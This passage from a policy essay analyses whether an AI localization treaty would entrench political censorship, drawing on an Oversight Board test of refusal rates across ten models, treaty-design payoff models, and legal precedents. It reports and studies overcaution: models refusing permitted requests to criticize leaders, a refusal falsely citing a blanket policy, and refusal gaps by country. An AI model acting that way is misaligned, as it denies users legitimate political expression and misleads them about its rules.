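There is less evidence on AI. Just Security's essay describes a November 2025 experiment in which Gazzetta, a media research lab, tested what chatbots reveal about labor organizing in China. DeepSeek's chatbot was more knowledgeable about the subject than ChatGPT or Gemini but suppressed information about it more aggressively. The essay also discusses Pathumma, a model that Thailand's science agency released in early 2025 to reflect Thai context and culture. The essay predicts that models built under government pressure will include Thailand's restrictions on speech, but it doesn't test Pathumma.

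Thai users might not escape those restrictions by using an American model. When the Oversight Board asked for a protest flyer about Thailand's king, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five times.

If the treaty replaced a heavily censored domestic model with a less censored foreign one, the extra harm to users (h in the joining model) could be negative. But Pogge warns against judging an arrangement only by whether something else was worse. He points out that segregation in the American South still harmed Black Americans, even though slavery had been worse. He asks instead whether a feasible alternative would have avoided the harm. So even if the foreign chatbot is better than the domestic one, that doesn't justify a treaty right over political speech if a narrower right would have secured the same agreement.

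### Are disclosed limits better than hidden ones?

Supporters could also argue that a treaty would make censorship more open. OpenAI already promises to tell ChatGPT users when the law requires it to omit something. The Oversight Board wants developers to also name the country and the restriction, and to disclose both formal government requests and informal pressure.

Such notices would improve on some current refusals. When the Board asked for a flyer criticizing Turkey's president, Claude Sonnet 4 once replied that it could not write one about any political figure in any country. But it wrote all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would have wrongly believed that the model refused all such requests.

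Visible censorship can also provoke people to seek out other censored material. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got software to evade the block and then used it to reach other blocked sites. But most of these people had lost something they used every day. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to uncensored foreign websites and found that access alone had little effect on how much political news they read. Students read more only after the researchers also encouraged them to try foreign news, and many then kept reading it.

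A notice that part of an answer is missing may therefore help curious users but do little for most others. It could also make censorship look more acceptable, because an omission justified by a law and a treaty seems more orderly than an unexplained refusal. To find out whether users benefit overall, researchers could ask the localized model, its global version and the domestic alternative the same questions from inside the country. They could then check whether people who see a notice find the missing information.

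### The Oversight Board's test of spread

Restrictions on political speech already seem to affect users far from the countries that impose them. In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five "restrictive" jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five "permissive" ones that have no such laws or barely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

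For each jurisdiction, the Board wrote requests about a public office, a named leader, an institution and the government in general. Two requests asked for criticism in the form of a protest flyer or a satirical poem, three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for text that joked about or justified violence. The Board repeated each combination five times, making 14,000 requests. It received 13,524 responses, and the remaining requests failed for technical reasons.

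Reviewers labeled a sample of the responses as refusals or compliance, and the Board used their labels to build automatic classifiers for the rest. On a separate sample, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

The average refusal rates given earlier, 14% for permissive jurisdictions and 34% for restrictive ones, cover only requests for help criticizing those in power. The other requests showed no such gap. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and refused violent requests 94% of the time for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. For both groups, most models refused flyers, which people might use at a real protest, more often than poems.

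When models did answer, however, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting restrictive ones. The stated reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the responses that advised against protesting a restrictive government, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Much of that advice therefore seems to have come more from concern for the user's safety than from approval of the government.

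### Large differences between models

The study gives separate refusal rates for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive | Refusals, restrictive | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
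| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | 43 |

The overall averages imply that the other two, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly 45% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 66% of those about restrictive ones.

Three of the ten models treated the two groups almost equally, so training on the internet doesn't make the gap unavoidable. But GPT-5.2 did so by refusing nearly a quarter of all requests, so equal treatment doesn't necessarily protect free expression. Chinese origin doesn't explain the gap, since DeepSeek's models had about the same gap as Meta's Llama. A single company policy is also unlikely to explain the results, since Google made both Gemini 3 Flash, which refused nothing, and Gemini 3 Pro, which refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries.

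Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, because it has strong protections for free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. The rate was especially high in the two Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer criticizing Taiwan's president. Taiwanese law can't explain this. The models may have learned to be cautious about subjects that are sensitive for China, whoever is being criticized.

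The Board could not determine the causes. It suggests that the training data may have contributed, that safety training may have made the models avoid political risk, and that companies may have responded to government pressure or legal liability. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by developers could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. The models' own explanations don't establish the cause, because a model can give a plausible reason unrelated to why it refused. The companies could probably narrow down the causes, but several did not immediately answer questions about the study, according to *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026).

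The Board used only English and sent its requests from Australia, so the study doesn't show what a user in Bangkok would get when writing in Thai. It tested the underlying models rather than the chatbots most people use, with the cloud providers' extra safety filters switched off. It covered only five jurisdictions in each group, and developers have since released newer models.

### Would a treaty make the spread worse?

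No treaty right existed when the Board ran its test, so refusing to grant one would not stop restrictions from spreading to foreign users. But if restrictions reach those users without anyone openly ordering it, a formal duty to apply them could make the problem worse.

Whether local rules affect users in other countries depends largely on how a developer applies them. Filters and standing instructions that cover only users in Thailand should leave answers in Australia unchanged. Training one worldwide model on every member's rules would be riskier, because the model would have to distinguish a user in Thailand from a user asking about Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro already seems to confuse the two. It declined one of the Board's requests for a flyer about the Thai king, citing lèse-majesté laws, although the request came from Australia.

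A territorial rule might even limit censorship that now crosses borders to the country that demands it. In June 2020 the video-call company Zoom closed the accounts of activists in the United States and Hong Kong after China's government complained about their online meetings to commemorate the Tiananmen Square killings. Zoom restored the accounts and said it would develop a way to block participants by location. That would still have let China exclude people in China from the meetings, but not people elsewhere.

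Censorship can also spread through training data, though more slowly. According to Tang, the May 2026 *Nature* study of ChatGPT's English and Chinese answers about democracy in China also found that American models are vulnerable to foreign influence when they learn from non-English text that governments have shaped. Hannah Waight, one of its authors, points out that institutions and power have already shaped the information that models learn from. If censored chatbots wrote a large share of the Thai or Vietnamese text on the internet, future models could learn from it, including models built for users elsewhere. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an outside expert, suggests that developers avoid counting thousands of copies of one state narrative as independent sources and test their models in several languages.

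This kind of harm would fall partly on people outside the treaty's authoritarian members, so the earlier estimate of harm to users leaves it out. Researchers could measure it by repeating the Board's requests in several languages before and after a developer introduces a localized version. They would need to send requests from both inside the country and abroad, and run the same test on a developer that had not localized its model. If refusals of requests from abroad rose only for the developer that had localized, that would be good evidence that the local rules had spread.

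## Can the offer be designed so that it does not select for censorship?

The four-state example gave every member the same unlimited right, including control over political speech. Organizers could instead narrow the right, make its use public, let states choose other benefits in its place, or grant it only where courts or human rights bodies can review the rules. Each change affects which states join and what the states offering the treaty give up.

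### Leaving out political criticism

The simplest change is to have the right cover only language, ordinary law and public-interest rules. A government could have a chatbot answer in Gulf Arabic, apply local tenancy law and refuse sexual role-play with minors, but it could not stop the chatbot from criticizing ministers. A treaty could also copy the guarantee in OpenAI's localization terms that ChatGPT users will have easy access to safety-critical information. A ministry could not then use the right to hide an epidemic or a chemical leak.

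Suppose this halves the right's value to autocracies, from 6 to 3. With b still at 3, the capable autocracy would gain 6 and lose 8 by joining, so it stays out, as does the capable democracy. The narrow right attracts no censors, but the treaty's only two members could never have built frontier AI.

To attract the capable states, the organizers have to raise b. Suppose they raise it to 6, and the narrow right is worth 2 to democracies instead of 1. The capable autocracy then gets 9 and the capable democracy exactly 8, so both join. If the right is still worth only 1 to democracies, b has to be 7. A value of 2 is optimistic, but there is some reason to expect an increase. Many democracies refused to sign the Dubai telecommunications treaty partly because of what other governments might do with it, and a right that excludes political criticism would give them less to fear.

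With the narrow right, winning both capable states takes a payment of 6 to each of four members, or 24 in total. It would cost 28 with the broad right and 32 with no right. The narrow right costs less than the broad one here because uniform terms mean paying every member enough to win over the capable democracy, and the extra value that autocracies see in censorship does not lower that amount.

### Terms that stretch

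A government could still present political censorship as something milder. Turkey's many defamation requests to Google show how hard it is to tell from the label whether a request is political censorship, and "public order" and "national security" are looser terms than defamation.

A precise definition can still let censorship through. The US *CLOUD Act* (2018) lets foreign governments that have an agreement with the US order data directly from American companies when investigating serious crimes. The act does not define "serious crime", as *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement* points out, so the US and UK defined it themselves, as a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A similar threshold in an AI treaty would allow censorship, since Thailand punishes insults to the king with three to 15 years in prison. The act avoids this problem with a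 separate rule that no order may be used to infringe freedom of speech.

An AI treaty could likewise exclude any rule that protects officials from criticism of their public conduct, whatever the rule is called. Inspectors could check this with a version of the Oversight Board's test, asking the localized model and its global version to write flyers criticizing the local president and a foreign president. If only the localized model refused, and only for the local president, the treaty would not allow the rule.

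### The test for reservations

Treaty law already limits how far states can exempt themselves. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a state may not make a reservation that is incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explained in a 2011 guide that a reservation fails this test if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that undermines the treaty's reason for existing. The reservation must be worded clearly enough for others to judge this, and one meant to preserve a state's own laws must pass the same test. A reservation that fails is void even if other members accepted it, and the state normally remains bound by the whole treaty.

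Under a similar rule in an AI treaty, a ban on criticizing the president would have no effect, and the state would still have to forgo frontier AI. But drafters would first have to prohibit political restrictions expressly or write free expression into the treaty's purpose, because a censored chatbot does not undermine the purpose of limiting frontier AI. The guide also lets a state declare that it will not be bound without its reservation, so a capable state could threaten to leave.

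No international body automatically reviews reservations, so much depends on whether other members object. *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime* counts 597 objections to reservations to the main human rights treaties through 2014. The most common reason, given 419 times, was that the reservation violated the treaty's purpose, and the second most common was that it was vague. Each additional objection was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the likelihood that a state would withdraw its reservation. A review by the treaty's committee was associated with a rise of about 12 points in the same year.

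This is the closest evidence that outside scrutiny makes governments give up exemptions, but the analysis leaves out reservations to a whole treaty, such as Brunei's reservation to anything in the women's convention that may contradict its constitution or Islam. That gap matters because an open-ended claim to regulate "harmful" AI output would look much like Brunei's reservation. The two frontier states also have little experience of objecting to other countries' reservations. The United States made two of the objections and China none, while the Netherlands made 73.

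### Notices and a public register

Organizers could instead keep the right broad but require developers to tell users about every restriction and governments to list each one in a public register. Social media companies already do some of this. In 2024, Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts because of a government request, as the Oversight Board had recommended. The Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests too, including those about training.

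Disclosure would deter only governments that value secrecy. China publishes its rules for chatbots, so it would lose little from a register. A government that wanted a chatbot to promote its political line, as one unnamed source said the UAE did, would lose more, because people trust propaganda less when it is labeled. If disclosure cut the broad right's value to autocracies from 6 to 5, the capable autocracy would still join at b = 3, but a cut to 4 would keep it out. Nobody has measured how much governments value secrecy.

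Most democracies would give up little through disclosure, since they usually regulate through published laws and court orders. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains the economist Michael Spence's finding that a burdensome action can distinguish good candidates from bad ones only if the burden differs enough between them. Disclosure would therefore separate democracies from governments that censor secretly, but not from those that censor openly.

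The direct cost to frontier states would be small, mostly the developers' work on notices and a staff to run the register. Some entries could not be published in full, because a public list of phrases used by child abusers would help the abusers. Inspectors would have to see the full entries. Even an incomplete register would make other safeguards more useful, since members cannot object to rules they don't know about.

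### What a menu reveals

A treaty could offer states a choice between the broad right plus benefits worth 3, and benefits worth 8 without the right. Insurers can learn customers' risks in a similar way, from the policies they choose, which the Academy calls screening through self-selection. In the four-state example, the first option would be worth 9 to the autocracies and 4 to the democracies, so the autocracies would take the right and the democracies would take the larger benefits. Both capable states would join, for a total of 22. A government that gave up 5 units of chips and money for the right must value it at 5 or more, though this would not show how it planned to use the right.

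The menu is cheap because autocracies accept less money in return for the power to censor. But they would be the only members to hold that right, so the menu would produce the selection that critics fear. A menu with the narrow right avoids this but saves nothing, because the values placed on that right, 3 and 2, are too close together. The cheapest way to win both capable states is still to give everyone the narrow right and a payment of 6.

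Menus also give some members more than they need to join. The incapable democracy takes 8, although it would have joined for 3. Kerr (1995), in *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, finds the same problem in payments to developing countries under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If donors cannot see recipients' costs, recipients with low costs get more than they need. Kerr also finds it more efficient to agree on terms before countries learn their own costs. This is a reason to settle an AI treaty early, while middle powers are still unsure how close to the frontier they could get.

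Diplomats might still prefer a menu because it treats everyone alike. Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, show that a menu of two options could achieve most of the gains available in a climate treaty, without anyone classifying countries in advance. Countries that can cut emissions cheaply would choose a subsidy for each unit of effort, and the rest would pay a fixed sum into a fund. But Martimort and Sand-Zantman warn that countries may act as if their costs were higher than they are.

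Governments could be just as strategic about taking the right. If it brought bad publicity or stricter inspections that cost the capable autocracy more than 1, that government would take the 8 instead and censor by other means, so its choice would no longer distinguish it from a democracy. If both autocracies did this, the bill would rise to 32. The menu therefore works best if the organizers promise not to hold a government's choice against it, which limits how they can use what the choice reveals.

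A more detailed menu could offer a separate right for each kind of content. The Council of Europe's *European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages* (1992) works somewhat like this. Every member accepts a set of common principles, then chooses at least 35 specific commitments from a list and can add others later. The choices are public. The Dutch Treaty Database's *European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages* records, for instance, that Armenia chose the option that requires minority-language schooling only if enough families ask for it. In an AI treaty, a government that asked for control over public order but not over language would attract attention, but a careful censor would avoid this by asking for every right on the menu.

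### Courts and human rights review

The strictest change would give the right only to governments that accept independent checks. The CLOUD Act is a useful precedent because it also gives foreign governments a benefit involving American technology companies. The US attorney general must certify that a partner's laws protect privacy and civil liberties, considering the partner's record on the rule of law and free expression. A court or another independent authority in the partner country must be able to review each order for data. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) adds that partners need not match American law, and that Congress reviews agreements for renewal every five years.

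These conditions were partly meant to encourage governments to raise their legal standards, according to Project DISCO, a technology policy blog. The first two partners, Britain and Australia, already met most of them, so their agreements are weak evidence of reform, but they do show that an agreement can give its partners some leverage. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and American officials questioned whether this broke the data agreement. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain would drop the demand. The press later reported a new order limited to British users, so the pressure seems to have protected Americans more than Britons.

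The European Union offers better evidence that conditions can change a government's behavior. In a 2004 study of minority rights in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania, Judith Kelley found that governments mostly changed their policies when European institutions made membership depend on doing so. Persuasion alone rarely overcame strong domestic opposition. But EU membership is a far larger reward than control over a chatbot, so a similar condition in an AI treaty would probably achieve much less unless access to chips or models also depended on meeting it.

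In the four-state example, requiring independent courts would make the right worthless to autocracies. They could still join for the other benefits, but those would have to provide the full 8 that the capable autocracy needs. The table compares what it would take to win both capable states under each version, assuming that democracies value the narrow right at 2 and that political control does 2 units of harm to users in each autocracy that has it.

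| Version of the offer | Capable states that join at b = 3 | Cost with the same terms for all | Cost with separate deals | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No right | None | 32 | 22 | 0 |
| Broad right | Autocracy | 28 | 16 | 4 |
| Narrow right | None | 24 | 17 | 0 if the limits hold |
| Narrow right, independent courts required | None | 32 | 20 | 0 if the courts stay independent |
| Choice of broad right or benefits worth 8 | Does not apply | 22 | Does not apply | 4 |

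When harm to users is included, the narrow right has the lowest cost of any version, both with uniform terms and with separate deals. If democracies value it at only 1, its cost rises to 28 with uniform terms and 18 with separate deals. The menu, which costs 26 including the harm, would then cost less than the narrow right with uniform terms.

### Members that change after joining

A democracy may qualify for the right and later become repressive. Freedom House rated Hungary "Free" when it joined the EU in 2004, but lowered it to "Partly Free" in its 2019 report, the first time it had done so to an EU member. By then the EU had much less power over Hungary than it had over applicants. Suspending a member's voting rights requires the other members to agree unanimously at one stage, and Poland's government had promised to protect Hungary.

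Withholding money worked somewhat better. The EU froze billions of euros in funding for Hungary, which then passed laws to strengthen judicial independence. In December 2023 the European Commission released about €10 billion, just before a summit where it needed Hungary not to block decisions on Ukraine. Critics called this a political trade. A frontier state that needed a member's continued restraint could be similarly tempted to overlook that member's abuses.

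Regular renewal would at least let a treaty's members end the right without first proving a violation. But losing the right could end a state's reason to stay. With b at 6, either capable state in the example would be left with a gain of 6 against a loss of 8, so it would want to leave or cheat unless the penalty were high enough. Canceling one abusive rule is safer than canceling the whole right. Similarly, the CLOUD Act lets the US government refuse to apply an agreement to a particular order.

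### States that would fail the test

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are among the nine states that perhaps have the best prospects of building frontier AI outside the United States and China. Neither would pass a serious test of judicial independence. India might pass, but it rejected the NPT for dividing states into two classes and would probably resent a treaty that graded its courts.

Supporters of conditions can reply that the test should apply to each rule, regardless of the type of government proposing it. An international panel could approve an Emirati rule on Gulf Arabic but reject an Emirati ban on criticizing the ruling family, and it could also reject a German ban on criticizing ministers. The panel would not have to judge any government's political system. Autocracies would still be unable to use local rules for political control, so the organizers would have to offer the Gulf states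 more of something else.

The panel would also have to be independent of the frontier states. Under the CLOUD Act, the US attorney general decides which governments qualify, and no court can review that decision. Few governments would accept an American official judging their AI rules when American companies supply the models.
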